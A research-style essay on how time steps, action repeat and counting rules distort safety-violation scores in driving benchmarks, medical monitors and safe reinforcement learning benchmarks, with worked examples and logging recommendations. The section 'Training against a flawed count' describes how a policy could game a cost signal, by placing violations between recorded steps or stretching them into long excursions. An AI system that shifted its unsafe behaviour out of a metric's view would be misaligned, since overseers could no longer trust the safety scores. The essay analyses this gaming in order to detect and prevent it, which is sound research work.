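NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, checks more often. A simulated controller follows the plan for four seconds, and the software scores the result at 10 Hz (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024, *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*). The boxes of other road users come from recordings at 2 Hz, so the software interpolates between them. In the head-on example, at least three checks fall within the 0.36 s of overlap. But the extra checks would miss a brief swerve by the oncoming car between two recorded frames.

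NAVSIM also changes how a collision enters the score:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}.$$

NC is 1 if there is no at-fault collision, ½ if there is one with a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 for any other at-fault collision. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 if it doesn't. The other terms score time to collision, progress and comfort. Hitting a pedestrian gives a total of zero whether the boxes overlap at one check or at twenty, so the check rate matters only because it affects whether the collision is detected. The benchmark doesn't penalize some collisions, such as when another car drives into the back of the planner's car, because the recorded cars can't react.

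Closed-loop tests go further and let the plan affect what happens next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey, recommends treating open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators, since they can't show whether a car recovers from its own errors. The closed-loop tests count collisions in quite different ways:

- nuPlan multiplies its score by 0, ½ or 1 for each of several hard requirements, including at-fault collisions, as *PC-Diffuser* (2026) explains.
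- NeuroNCAP reports the share of trials with a collision, and a separate score that gives partial credit for hitting something more slowly. *PrismAD* (2026) reports both.
- HUGSIM, which Look used, ends the run at the first collision. Its score is the share of the route completed times an average of per-step scores.

A rate per step can still mislead. On HUGSIM, all sixteen hand-written planners that Look tested collided less often per driven step than UniAD's planner, but fourteen of them also drove more slowly and covered less distance. A car at half the speed takes twice as many steps per kilometre, so its collision rate per step halves if it hits as many things per kilometre.

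Closed-loop results are also harder to compare than scores from a fixed recording, because a planner that scores differently in two simulators may have driven differently. Researchers can rule this out by saving the runs and scoring the same files with each method.

### Crash costs per step and infractions per event

MetaDrive and CARLA, two driving simulators that researchers use for reinforcement learning, penalize crashes differently. MetaDrive's safe-driving tasks follow the pattern of Safety Gym, adding a cost at each step where the environment registers a crash or the car is off the road. CARLA's standard score counts infractions. Li and Cui describe this driving score as the share of the route completed multiplied by an infraction score, which falls as the number of infractions rises.

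Suppose a car scrapes along another vehicle for 2 s, loses contact for 0.3 s and scrapes it again for 1 s. If the environment adds 1 to the cost for every step in contact, the cost is 30 at 10 steps per second and 60 at 20. A rule that multiplies the score by 0.6 for each collision depends on how the software merges contacts instead of on the step length. The result is 0.6 if the software counts the two scrapes as one collision and 0.36 if it counts them separately.

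The two methods can also rank drives differently. A second car bumps into ten different vehicles for 0.1 s each. At 10 steps per second, its cost is 10, a third of the scrape's cost. If each bump counts as an infraction, the score drops to 0.006.

An infraction count depends on how far the car drove. In Li and Cui's results on a CARLA benchmark with long routes, an older planner called CILRS has a better infraction score than another, Roach (0.75 compared with 0.43), but CILRS completed only 10% of the route on average, while Roach completed 96%. The combined driving scores are 7.8 for CILRS and 41.6 for Roach.

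### Pulse oximeters with different averaging times

The clearest evidence comes from hospital pulse oximeters, which shine red and infrared light through the skin to calculate how much of the blood's haemoglobin carries oxygen. Single readings are noisy, so the device averages them over several seconds. Doctors then count desaturations, which are periods when the average is below a threshold such as 80%.

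Vagedes, Bialkowski and colleagues (2014), in *A Conversion Formula for Comparing Pulse Oximeter Desaturation Rates*, saved the raw light measurements from 12 preterm infants, 170 hours in total. With the manufacturer's help, they processed the same measurements with seven averaging times from 3 to 16 s. They found that the number of desaturations per hour, D, follows a power law in the averaging time T:

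$$D_2 = D_1\left(\frac{T_2}{T_1}\right)^{c}.$$

The exponent c depends on the threshold and on the minimum duration for a desaturation to count. For the 80% threshold, c goes from −1.08 with a minimum of 1 s to +0.33 with a minimum of 30 s. The table applies the formula, starting each column from 100 events at an averaging time of 3 s.

| Averaging time | At least 1 s long | At least 10 s | At least 20 s | At least 30 s |
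|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 s | 58 | 95 | 108 | 119 |
| 8 s | 35 | 91 | 117 | 139 |
| 10 s | 27 | 90 | 121 | 149 |
| 12 s | 22 | 88 | 124 | 159 |
| 14 s | 19 | 87 | 127 | 167 |
| 16 s | 16 | 86 | 130 | 175 |

Increasing the averaging time from 3 to 16 s removes five out of six desaturations overall, but increases the number lasting at least 20 s by 30%. In an earlier study by the same group, only 4% of all desaturations lasted that long with 3 s averaging. If that share holds for the 80% threshold, it rises to about a third with 16 s averaging. The same infants would then appear to have fewer but longer desaturations.

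A simplified signal shows why. Suppose the true oxygen level is 90%, falls instantly to 70% in each desaturation, and later returns instantly to 90%. The threshold is 80%, and the device takes a plain average over the last W seconds. This average falls below 80% only when more than half of the window lies in a drop, so the device misses drops shorter than W/2. It also misses a recovery shorter than W/2 between two long drops, and so records them as one.

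Let the signal contain one drop of 4 s on its own and, later, two drops of 15 s with 4 s between them.

| | 3 s average | 10 s average |
|---|---|---|
| Desaturations | 3 | 1 |
| Desaturations of at least 20 s | 0 | 1 |
| Longest desaturation | 15 s | 34 s |
| Total time below 80% | 34 s | 34 s |

The total time is equal only because the lost drop happens to be as long as the lost recovery. Vagedes and colleagues show a similar pattern in a real recording, which has six desaturations when averaged over 3 s, three over 10 s and one over 16 s. Only the 16 s version contains a desaturation lasting at least 15 s.

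Averaging hides short events more than infrequent sampling does. An unaveraged reading every 10 s would catch the 4 s drop 40% of the time, so the estimate of unsafe time would be right over many such drops, whereas the 10 s average misses the drop every time.

The averaging time can also affect whether a patient looks normal. Vagedes and colleagues cite reference values for healthy newborns, recorded with an averaging time of 2 to 4 s, in which the highest rate was 47.1 desaturations below 90% per hour. Their formula converts this to 16.4 per hour at 10 s. A baby with 20 per hour on a 10 s device would seem well within the original range, but the same baby would have about 57 per hour on a 3 s device, which is above it. A cost budget stated without units has the same problem. The converted rates are rough because the exponents in the formula come from preterm infants with frequent breathing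 pauses.

Within that group, the formula predicts well. Vagedes and colleagues derived the exponents from half of the infants and predicted the rates of the other half with a median error of about 4%. But a reader can only use the formula if a paper gives the averaging time. *Averaging Times for Pulse Oximeter Measurements*, a review of articles in five leading sleep medicine journals, found that most studies didn't report it. The studies that did used averaging times ranging from single heartbeats to 10 s, and none explained the choice.

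### Minimum durations for low glucose

Continuous glucose monitors measure sugar in the fluid under the skin, many of them every five minutes. Researchers scoring these recordings usually vary the definition of an event rather than the averaging. *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia* lists 6,010 events below 70 mg/dL by duration, so readers can recount them using different minimum durations.

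| Low readings in a row required | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,010 | 100% |
| 2 | 5,438 | 90% |
| 3 | 4,642 | 77% |
| 4 | 3,757 | 63% |
| 6 | 2,239 | 37% |

The paper calls events of 15 minutes or longer "sustained". Its text gives 1,368 sustained events and 4,642 shorter ones, but its table has the two counts the other way round.

Studies measure the length of an event differently, so two 15-minute rules can require different numbers of low readings. *Clustering of Hypoglycemia Events in Patients With Hyperinsulinism* counts a single low reading as a five-minute event. The study of predictive alerts measures from the first low reading to the first normal one, so three low readings make 15 minutes. *Glycemic Variability and Fluctuations in Cognitive Status* also requires 15 minutes, but between two low readings, which takes four low readings. *Electrocardiograpic responses during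 spontaneous hypoglycaemia in people with type 1 diabetes* requires 20 minutes from the first low reading to the first normal one, which also takes four. In the table, going from three readings to four removes 885 events, or 15% of the total.

A rule that needs four readings also has no exact cutoff in duration. It always counts a low period of 20 minutes and never counts one shorter than 15 minutes. It counts a 17-minute period 40% of the time, depending on when the readings fall.

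The rules for ending an event also affect the count. In the study of cognitive status, an event ends only after 15 minutes above the threshold, so a brief recovery doesn't split it in two. *Continuous glucose monitoring demonstrates low risk of clinically significant hypoglycemia* follows an international consensus in which an event starts after 15 minutes below 54 mg/dL and ends only after 15 minutes at 70 or more. A patient whose glucose moves between 50 and 65 all night has one event under this rule, but could have many if each reading above 54 ended an event.

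### What carries over to robots

The same arithmetic applies to a robot's force sensor. If the sensor averages over 20 milliseconds and the threshold lies halfway between the resting force and the contact force, a contact of 8 milliseconds disappears, and two longer contacts 8 milliseconds apart become one. Readings can also be miscounted in the same way. At 50 Hz, "unsafe for at least 0.1 s" can mean six unsafe checks if the code measures to the last unsafe check, or five if it measures to the next safe one.

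There is no reason to expect the sixfold difference for a robot, because the size of the effect depends on how long the excursions last compared with the window or the check interval. For example, checks at 10 Hz miss most excursions of 0.03 s but none of 0.4 s. Even for the same infants, c changed sign depending on the minimum duration.

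## When the ranking of policies reverses

A counting rule that scales every policy's cost by the same factor can change which policies meet a budget, but not which one looks safest. When actions are repeated, the "last" rule scales costs this way on average. The "any" rule can reverse the order of two policies because it shrinks the cost of a long excursion much more than that of a short one.

### One long excursion or twenty short ones

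Suppose two policies each run for 1,000 base steps at 50 Hz, which takes 20 seconds. Policy A has one excursion of 30 base steps. Policy B has 20 excursions of one base step each, with at least one safe step between them. With summed costs, A scores 30 and fails a budget of 25, while B scores 20 and passes.

Now group the same base steps in fours, as a wrapper with an action repeat of four would. (A real repeat would also change the motion, which stays fixed here.)

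| Score | Policy A | Policy B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over base steps | 30 | 20 | B |
| Any rule, repeat of four | 8 or 9 | 10 to 20 | A |
| Last rule, repeat of four | 7 or 8 | 5 on average | B |
| Number of excursions | 1 | 20 | A |
| Longest excursion | 30 steps | 1 step | B |

Under the any rule, both policies meet the budget of 25, and A always scores lower than B. B scores 20 if each of its excursions falls in a different repeat, and never below 10, because at most two excursions can fall in the same four-step repeat. Dividing the budget by four, to 6.25, makes both policies fail under the any rule. The smaller budget does restore the original result under the last rule, with A failing and B passing on average.

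A graded cost can favour either policy. If the excursions are intrusions into round hazards 0.4 m wide, A might drive slowly through the centre of one at an average depth of 10 cm, while B clips the edges at 1 m/s and never goes deeper than 0.25 mm. Depth multiplied by time is then 0.06 metre-seconds for A and less than 0.0001 for B, which favours B. If the excursions are contacts with a person, A might lean on an arm with 10 N for 0.6 s, while B strikes it 20 times with 50 N for 0.02 s each. Force multiplied by time is then 6 newton-seconds for A and 20 for B, which favours A.

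Either preference can be reasonable, but the any rule can switch it without anyone having chosen to.

The example is not a contrived extreme. Let a policy have N unsafe base steps in E excursions, and let k be the action repeat. If no two excursions share a repeat, adding up the earlier formula for one excursion gives an average total of

$$\frac{1}{k}\,N + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) E .$$

The any rule therefore computes a weighted average of the unsafe steps and the number of excursions, and a longer repeat moves the weight towards the excursions. If A has more unsafe steps and B has more excursions, the order reverses when

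$$(k-1)(E_B - E_A) > N_A - N_B .$$

For these two policies, the condition is 19(k − 1) > 10, which already holds for a repeat of two. A then scores 15 or 16, and B scores 20.

### When the order cannot change

Suppose both policies run for the same number of steps, and the second is unsafe at every step where the first is unsafe. The first policy then can't score worse on the sum, the any rule, the last rule or the longest excursion, because adding unsafe steps never lowers any of these. But the first policy can still have more excursions. If the second policy is unsafe for 30 steps in a row and the first is unsafe at every other one of those steps, the second has one excursion and the first has 15.

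This condition holds when someone scores the same recording with two hazard sizes, since every intrusion into the smaller hazard is also an intrusion into the larger one. Two separately trained policies rarely satisfy it, because they are in different places at any given step.

Weaker conditions are more useful for comparing trained policies. By the formula above, a policy with no more unsafe steps and no more excursions than another can't score worse on average under the any rule. However the unsafe steps are spread, the recorded total for N unsafe steps lies between N/k and N, because each repeat of k steps with a violation contains between one and k unsafe steps. With a repeat of four, a policy with more than four times as many unsafe base steps as another therefore always scores worse.

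The last rule has no such limit, because it could in principle miss every unsafe step. With random timing, it preserves the order on average, but a single episode can still reverse it. Policy B scores higher than A in about 7% of episodes if the timings of its excursions are independent. This almost never happens when the scores are averaged over ten episodes.

### EMCC and the longest unsafe run

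EMCC (expected maximum consecutive cost steps) was designed to reveal long unsafe excursions that a cost rate doesn't show. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Boedecker divide the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length. They keep the largest of these shares from each rollout, a batch of episodes collected between policy updates. They then discard some of these values, depending on a chosen risk level, and average the rest. They do this separately for each third of training, so that a dangerous start is still visible when the final policy is safe.

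For the two policies above, the shares are 0.03 for A and 0.001 for B. Dividing by the episode's length also keeps early termination from making a policy look safer than it is. If an episode ends after ten steps, five of them unsafe, its summed cost is only 5, even though the policy was unsafe for half of the episode, possibly without a break.

On the task Circle2D-1, with episodes of 50 steps and three random seeds, the cost rate and EMCC ranked two algorithms differently.

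| | SAC-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rate over training | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| EMCC in the last third of training | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Final cost per episode (limit 5) | 3.32 | 9.39 |

SAC-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate but the higher EMCC in every third of training. Its EMCC of 0.43 corresponds to a run of 21 or 22 unsafe steps out of 50, compared with 11 for TRPO-Lagrangian. It also finished within the cost limit, which TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded. A policy can have long unsafe runs and still have a low average cost if those runs are rare. For example, a policy that is unsafe for 21 steps in one episode out of six, and safe in the others, has an average cost of only 3.5.

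A rollout was a single episode for SAC-Lagrangian but ten episodes for TRPO-Lagrangian. The largest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value, so this difference should have raised EMCC for TRPO-Lagrangian and doesn't explain why SAC-Lagrangian had the higher value. However, the comparison used only three seeds, and on another task, PointCircle1, the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction. The results show that the choice of aggregation can change a published ranking. Eckel and colleagues did not vary the time step, so the results don't show its effect.

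EMCC depends on the time step, though less than a sum does. If an episode lasts a fixed number of seconds, halving the time step doubles the number of steps in both the run and the episode, so their ratio stays the same. But the ratio changes if the episode has a fixed number of steps. In a 1,000-step episode, a 0.6 s excursion takes up 3% of the steps at 50 Hz and 1.5% at 25 Hz. More frequent checks can also detect a brief safe gap that splits a long run in two.

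Action repeat can reverse the EMCC ranking of two policies. Suppose policy B's 20 unsafe steps come exactly four steps apart, so that 20 consecutive repeats each contain one. Under the "any" rule, B then has an unbroken run of 20 unsafe decisions out of 250, or 0.08, while policy A's longest run is at most 9 out of 250, or 0.036. Under the "last" rule, B scores 0.08 if its unsafe steps fall on the recorded steps and zero otherwise.

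### Safety Gym's pass mark

A reversal matters more when the ranking depends on a threshold, as in Ray and colleagues' rule, which ranks every agent that violates the constraints below every agent that satisfies them. Among compliant agents trained for equally long, one dominates another if it is better on either reward or cost rate and no worse on the other. Ray and colleagues present this rule as one option and accept that others suit other situations.

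Later papers also put compliance with the cost limit ahead of reward. Ji and colleagues print costs in grey or black depending on whether they exceed the limit, and mark the highest reward among the compliant algorithms in green. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) also require compliance for a high ranking, then compare rewards and break near-ties by how quickly the cost fell during training.

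Results that Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, reprint from an existing collection give another example of how much can depend on a few steps. Four algorithms trained on the Car robot's Goal task with a cost limit of 25:

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 23.2 | 28.2 ± 4.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 22.2 | 26.2 ± 6.1 |
| FOCOPS | 21.5 | 28.1 |
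| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.8 | 23.4 ± 10.8 |

Only PPO-Lagrangian passes, so it ranks first, although its reward is 38% below that of TRPO-Lagrangian. The two algorithms' costs differ by 2.8 steps, or about a tenth of a second for this robot, which is well within the spread of either cost. If a rule missed 12% of all unsafe steps, all four algorithms would pass. Constrained Policy Optimization, which had ranked below PPO-Lagrangian, would then rank first because it has the highest reward of the four.

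A pass mark is still defensible, because if the limit expresses a real requirement, extra reward shouldn't compensate for breaking it. But the rule treats an estimated cost as if it were exact. Ray and colleagues relax this rule when they average over several environments, and accept a violation that is indistinguishable from zero given the noise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) describes a soft margin for deciding whether a policy breaks its constraint, because the constraint concerns an average that researchers can only estimate from samples. Such a margin handles random error, but it doesn't help if the counting rule misses three quarters of the unsafe steps every time.

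Measures that record only the excess over the limit can also magnify a miscount. To compare environments, Ray and colleagues divide an agent's excess cost by that of the unconstrained algorithm PPO:

$$\bar M_c = \frac{\max(0,\, J_c - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\, J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d)} .$$

J_c is the average cost per episode, d is the limit, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose an agent's average cost is 120 per episode and PPO's is 104. With a limit of 25, the agent's normalised violation is 95/79, or about 1.2. If the last rule cuts both costs to a quarter, they become 30 and 26, and the normalised violation rises to 5. An agent whose cost was 100 or less before the cut would then have a violation of zero.

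Counting violations over training has the same problem. *CSPO* (2026) reports a "violation frequency", the share of epochs after the first 30% of training in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit. Suppose this average is spread evenly between 20 and 40 and the limit is 25. The violation frequency is then 75%. If the code records only a quarter of the cost, the recorded average falls between 5 and 10, and the violation frequency is zero.

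### The SafeDreamer comparison

SafeDreamer learns a model of its environment from camera images, as LAMBDA does, and uses the model's predictions to train or plan safe behaviour. Huang, Ji and colleagues tested both on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs per task. They report that SafeDreamer earned rewards similar to LAMBDA's with 94.3% lower costs.

The two methods have the same listed values for the two settings that matter most here, an action repeat of four and a cost limit of 2.0. LAMBDA originally used a repeat of two and a limit of 25, so Huang, Ji and colleagues changed both. They chose a limit of 2.0 rather than zero because a learned model may predict a small cost even in a completely safe state, and a limit of zero could then rule out every plan.

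The counting rule alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large. A 94.3% reduction means that LAMBDA's recorded cost was about 17.5 times SafeDreamer's. The any rule can leave at most three quarters of the unsafe steps uncounted at this repeat, so even if the code used it, LAMBDA would still have had more than four times as many unsafe steps as SafeDreamer.

This calculation assumes that the 94.3% compares average costs. Huang, Ji and colleagues normalise their results as Ray and colleagues do, and the percentage would mean something different if they used the excess over the limit. If the cost fell from 10 to 2.46 with a limit of 2.0, the excess would fall from 8 to 0.46, a reduction of 94%, but the cost itself would fall by only 75%.

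The two methods also apply their equal limits differently in training. Both estimate cost over 15 steps in the learned model. LAMBDA compares the average of these estimates with the limit, whereas the version of SafeDreamer that produced the 94.3% figure uses their sum. For the same estimates, the sum is 15 times the average, so a limit of 2.0 is much stricter for SafeDreamer. Huang, Ji and colleagues introduced the sum to bring the cost closer to zero, and report that it did. This is a legitimate part of their method, but some of the improvement may come from the stricter target.

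The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the time step, because every method in it with a listed action repeat used a repeat of four. Doubling LAMBDA's action repeat may have made it more or less safe, and finding out which would require running it at the original repeat with the new limit.

### The PIGDreamer comparison

PIGDreamer is a similar method that also trains on information the robot won't have later, such as the exact positions of hazards. Huang, Wang and colleagues compared it with Safe SLAC and LAMBDA on five tasks. They write that they changed only one setting of the two older methods, raising the action repeat from two to four, but their tables also list a cost limit of 2.0 for both instead of the original 25. They report that Safe SLAC had considerable violations and that LAMBDA failed to ensure safety.

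The repeat and the cost limit changed together, so we can't conclude from the results that the longer repeat made Safe SLAC unsafe. The new limit alone could turn a compliant policy into a serious violator, since an average cost of 20 is within a limit of 25 but ten times a limit of 2.0. The longer repeat may have contributed. With the Point robot's base step of 0.02 s, Safe SLAC received a new image every 0.08 s instead of every 0.04 s, and a robot moving at 1 m/s covers 8 cm in 0.08 s.

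The longer repeat wasn't chosen to help Safe SLAC, either. The SafeDreamer paper made the same change earlier and explains that it had helped SafeDreamer and LAMBDA. Safe SLAC was already sensitive to its penalty's learning rate at the old limit, so it may well have needed retuning for a limit less than a tenth as large.

At a limit of 2.0, a single hazard crossing can decide whether a policy passes. Both papers average over ten test episodes, so a policy passes with at most 20 unsafe steps in total. Crossing a hazard 0.4 m wide in a straight line at 1 m/s takes exactly 20 base steps. With summed costs, a policy passes with one crossing in the ten episodes but fails with two. Under the "any" rule with a repeat of four, each crossing costs 5.75 on average, so a policy with three crossings would usually pass. Both papers' settings tables list the repeat but not the rule for combining its costs.

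PIGDreamer's results vary by more than this limit. For the Car robot's Goal task, the paper reports a cost of 0.43 in one table, 0.93 in another and 4.2 in a third, perhaps because the runs or the length of training differed. The first two figures meet the limit, and the third is more than double it.

The third table also compares algorithms with unequal limits. PIGDreamer trained with a limit of 2, and the others with 25. These are the averages over four tasks:

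| | TRPO-Lagrangian | PIGDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| Cost | 24.9 | 6.0 |
| Judged by its own limit | passes | fails |
| Judged by a limit of 25 | passes | passes |
| Judged by a limit of 2 | fails | fails |

PIGDreamer looks better on both reward and cost, and it clearly ranks first with a common limit of 25. But if each algorithm has to meet the limit it trained with, TRPO-Lagrangian ranks first under Safety Gym's rule. PIGDreamer's lower cost is also partly the intended effect of a lower limit. In SafeDreamer's tests with different limits, a lower limit brought the cost closer to zero and tended to reduce the reward.

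### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied only the action repeat or the check rate in a safe reinforcement learning benchmark and reported violations. The closest result comes from *Combining RL and IL using a dynamic, performance-based modulation over learning signals* (2024), which tested navigation policies on a simulated Husky, a wheeled robot, at 5 Hz and 50 Hz. The robot crashed more often at 5 Hz. The paper attributes this to skidding, which the policy could correct sooner at 50 Hz.

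The time limit in these tests rose from 400 steps to 4,000, so an episode could last 80 seconds at either frequency. That makes the crash rates reasonably comparable, since a crash counts once however many steps it lasts. But the new step limit made the average number of steps and the average reward differ hugely between the two frequencies. The experiment is good evidence that slow control changed this robot's behaviour, but it compares only two frequencies and doesn't vary the checks separately.

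Other studies varied the frequency more systematically but measured performance:

- *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared action repeats on simulated walking tasks. The repeat had a significant effect on learning, except on HalfCheetah, which was not very sensitive to it.
- *TARC* (2025) let policies choose how long to hold each action, up to a maximum. A small remote-controlled car kept a high reward at average frequencies from 10 Hz down to 4 Hz. A four-legged robot's reward collapsed once the penalty for making decisions became too large.
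- *DiabAgent* (2026) controlled simulated blood glucose with decisions every 15 to 120 minutes. In one of its settings, going from 120 to 15 minutes improved a composite score by 10.5 points in one scenario and 3.7 in the other.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) is the most relevant paper for rankings. When the decision rate fell from 31.25 Hz to about 7.8 Hz, the paper's own method largely kept its performance, while the competing controllers lost more. The number of pairwise comparisons in which it was significantly better rose from 8 to 13. Algorithms can therefore respond quite differently to the same change in frequency. If the same holds for safety, using an action repeat of four for every method may still favor some methods over others.

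### Training against a flawed count

So far, the flawed count has only changed the scores of finished policies, but during training it can also change how a policy learns to behave. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want out of the reward function and into the cost function, since a badly designed cost function can also produce an unsafe agent. They reply that researchers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards. That might help define what counts as unsafe, but a learned cost function still misses whatever happens at steps where it isn't evaluated.

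An undercount makes training too lenient. When a policy exploits the undercount, it also shifts towards the kinds of unsafe behaviour that the counting rule misses. These kinds differ from rule to rule.

Under the last rule, the policy makes every decision immediately after a recorded step, so it can learn which actions cause contacts that end before the next recorded step.

The any rule penalises long excursions lightly. With a repeat of four and a budget of 25, a single excursion can last 97 steps on average before it uses up the budget, compared with 25 under the sum rule. A policy that must sometimes touch an object would therefore do better with one long contact than with repeated short ones, and this incentive moves it from B's behaviour towards A's.

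A count of excursions can be even worse as a training signal. A robot that enters a hazard at the start of an episode and never leaves adds only one excursion to the count. If the cost is instead the longest run of unsafe steps, the robot can stay inside for 29 steps, step out for one and go back in. Over 1,000 steps, it is unsafe about 97% of the time, yet its longest run is shorter than policy A's.

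Whether policies learn these tricks has to be tested. The trajectory optimiser that jumped through a thin wall between two checks shows that optimisation can find such gaps, but it planned using the known times of the checks. A reinforcement learning policy has to find the gaps by trial and error, and randomness in its actions may make precise timing difficult. Long excursions under the "any" rule seem the more likely problem because they don't need precise timing.

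A log of every base step could help distinguish a policy that exploits the counting rule from a rule that simply undercounts violations. Suppose that, with a repeat of four, the last rule records about a quarter of the unsafe steps early in training, as expected if their timing is random. If this share falls steadily as the policy improves, the policy is probably shifting its violations to steps the rule doesn't count.

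## Measuring so that the time step does not decide the result

A log finer than the control step exposes a policy that exploits the gaps between checks. It also lets a researcher compute every kind of score for the same run and see how much each depends on the check rate. Most of the procedure below requires few extra resources, and only finished policies need the more resource-intensive steps.

### Record every physics step

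Safety Gym calculates its cost once, after the last of ten physics steps. A better logger stores the time, the signed distance to each hazard and the force of each contact after every physics step, so its sampling rate does not depend on the control frequency or action repeat. Anyone can then rescore the run with a different threshold.

Logging every physics step mostly takes extra storage. A 20-second episode with a physics step of 2 milliseconds has 10,000 readings. At 20 numbers per reading and 4 bytes per number, that makes 800 kB per episode, or 80 MB for 100 test episodes. A training run of a million environment steps would take about 800 MB. When thousands of copies of an environment run at once, the program can keep running totals instead of the full log, but then nobody can change the thresholds afterwards.

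On a real robot, the sensors limit how often distance can be measured. If the readings come from a camera at 30 frames per second, software cannot recover what happened between frames. The LΔ margin still shows which intervals between frames could contain a violation, so the researcher can report the unsafe time as a range.

Robot simulators already offer part of this. Isaac Lab, a framework for training simulated robots, has a contact sensor that can store past readings but by default keeps only the current one, according to *Source code for isaaclab.sensors.contact_sensor.contact_sensor_cfg*. In Isaac Lab's *Missing Contact because of bouncing*, a user with a physics step of 1/60 s and six physics steps per decision reports that bouncing causes missing contacts. The example in Isaac Lab's *Contact Sensor* keeps a history of six frames, which would cover all six of the user's physics steps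 if the sensor stores one frame per physics step.

No safe reinforcement learning benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to log cost at intervals shorter than the control step. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025), a small library, logs more detail than most, including a timestamp and severity for each violation. But it enforces its limits once per time step, so recording violations within a step would require changing the environment.

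### Put the budget in physical units

A budget of 25 steps for the Point robot becomes 0.5 seconds of unsafe time per 20-second episode. For collisions, it makes more sense to limit the number per hour or the probability of any collision in an episode.

Limits on rare events require a lot of testing. If a policy has no violations in n independent episodes, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation per episode is below

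$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The SafeDreamer and PIGDreamer tests use ten episodes, and ten clean episodes rule out only probabilities above 26%. Ruling out probabilities above 1% takes 299 clean episodes. If collisions occur independently at a constant rate, showing that they occur less than once per hour takes about three hours without one, or 540 episodes of 20 seconds.

Measuring the training cost in seconds also means retuning a Lagrangian method. At 50 Hz, an unsafe step adds 0.02 to the cost instead of 1. The penalty weight λ must be 50 times larger to produce the same penalty, while the excess cost that drives λ is 50 times smaller. With plain gradient updates, the learning rate of λ therefore has to rise by a factor of 2,500. It is easier to keep counting steps inside the algorithm and convert the budget from seconds to steps before training starts.

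### Report four scores side by side

The results table should report the unsafe time, the number of excursions, the worst severity and the share of episodes with any violation. With hazards, the earlier policy A has 0.6 seconds of unsafe time in one excursion up to 20 cm deep, while policy B has 0.4 seconds in 20 excursions no deeper than 0.25 mm. A reader who sees both rows can decide which policy suits a particular robot.

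The drawback is that the table may no longer show a single winner. A researcher who needs one should choose the main score before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever of the four scores ranks their method first.

Reports should state the excursion count with its threshold. *The perils of thresholding* (2014) shows that raising a threshold can increase or decrease the number of events, while their total duration only shrinks. Suppose a force has two peaks of 300 N with a dip to 150 N between them. A threshold of 100 N gives one event, 200 N gives two, and 350 N gives none.

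### Halve the check interval until the score settles

The refinement test computes a score from every 16th reading in the log, then from every 8th, and so on down to every reading. The motion is the same each time because the researcher only rereads the log. A reasonable rule is to stop when the average score over all test episodes has changed by less than 5% in two successive halvings of the interval between readings.

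Suppose a real robot has a distance sensor that takes 500 readings per second, each with an independent error of 5 mm (one standard deviation). The robot drives at 1 m/s through the centre of a hazard 0.4 m wide. Later it waits for 4 seconds, 5 mm outside another hazard. These are the expected scores, with the standard deviation of the unsafe time:

| Check interval | Unsafe time | Excursions, one threshold | Excursions, two thresholds |
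|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ms | 1.03 ± 0.13 s | 18 | 1 |
| 16 ms | 1.03 ± 0.09 s | 34 | 1 |
| 8 ms | 1.03 ± 0.07 s | 68 | 1 |
| 4 ms | 1.03 ± 0.05 s | 135 | 1 |
| 2 ms | 1.03 ± 0.03 s | 270 | 1 |

The unsafe time settles as the time step shrinks. The excursion count with one threshold doubles almost every time the step is halved, so no value in that column is worth publishing as a property of the robot.

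But the unsafe time converges to the wrong value. The robot was actually inside a hazard for 0.4 seconds. While it waited outside the second hazard, 16% of the readings were negative, which added 0.63 seconds. The refinement test detects errors that change with the check interval, so it misses a constant error like this one. In a simulator, this is easy to fix by computing the score from the exact position, even if the policy receives noisy observations.

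### Two thresholds or a minimum duration

For the last column, an excursion begins when a reading is more than 2 cm inside the hazard and ends when a later reading is more than 2 cm outside it. *Edaq530* (2010), which describes a measurement kit for science lessons, uses this method, taken from thermostats, to avoid counting false crossings in noisy signals. It defines hysteresis as the distance from the target level to either threshold.

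Two thresholds limit the count because the signal has to travel between them each time. Here, a new excursion requires 4 cm of movement outwards and 4 cm back. With exact readings and a top speed of 1 m/s, that takes at least 0.08 seconds, so 20 seconds can contain at most about 250 excursions at any check rate. *A Nonuniform-Sampling Theory for Static Multi-Threshold Sampling* (2026) uses a similar argument for sensors that record a signal whenever it reaches one of several levels. Tiny movements can make the signal cross the same level repeatedly, but once the sensor suppresses these repeats, the signal must travel the full gap between levels before the next recorded crossing, which limits the number of crossings.

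The thresholds should be several standard deviations of the noise away from the positions where a robot is likely to linger. In the example, a false start would take an error of five standard deviations, which is very unlikely even in 2,000 readings. However, intrusions shallower than about 2 cm are not counted. If they matter, the researcher can move both thresholds 2 cm outwards. The waiting robot then counts as one excursion and the total is two at every interval in the table, which is a more cautious count.

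A minimum duration can fail badly on a noisy signal, though it seems simpler. Suppose the robot waits 5 mm inside the hazard for 4 seconds, and 84% of its readings are negative, meaning unsafe. The rule counts only unbroken unsafe runs of at least 0.1 seconds. With a 32 ms time step, a run needs only four unsafe readings, and the rule counts about ten excursions. With a 2 ms time step, a run needs 50, so the rule will almost always miss the intrusion entirely.

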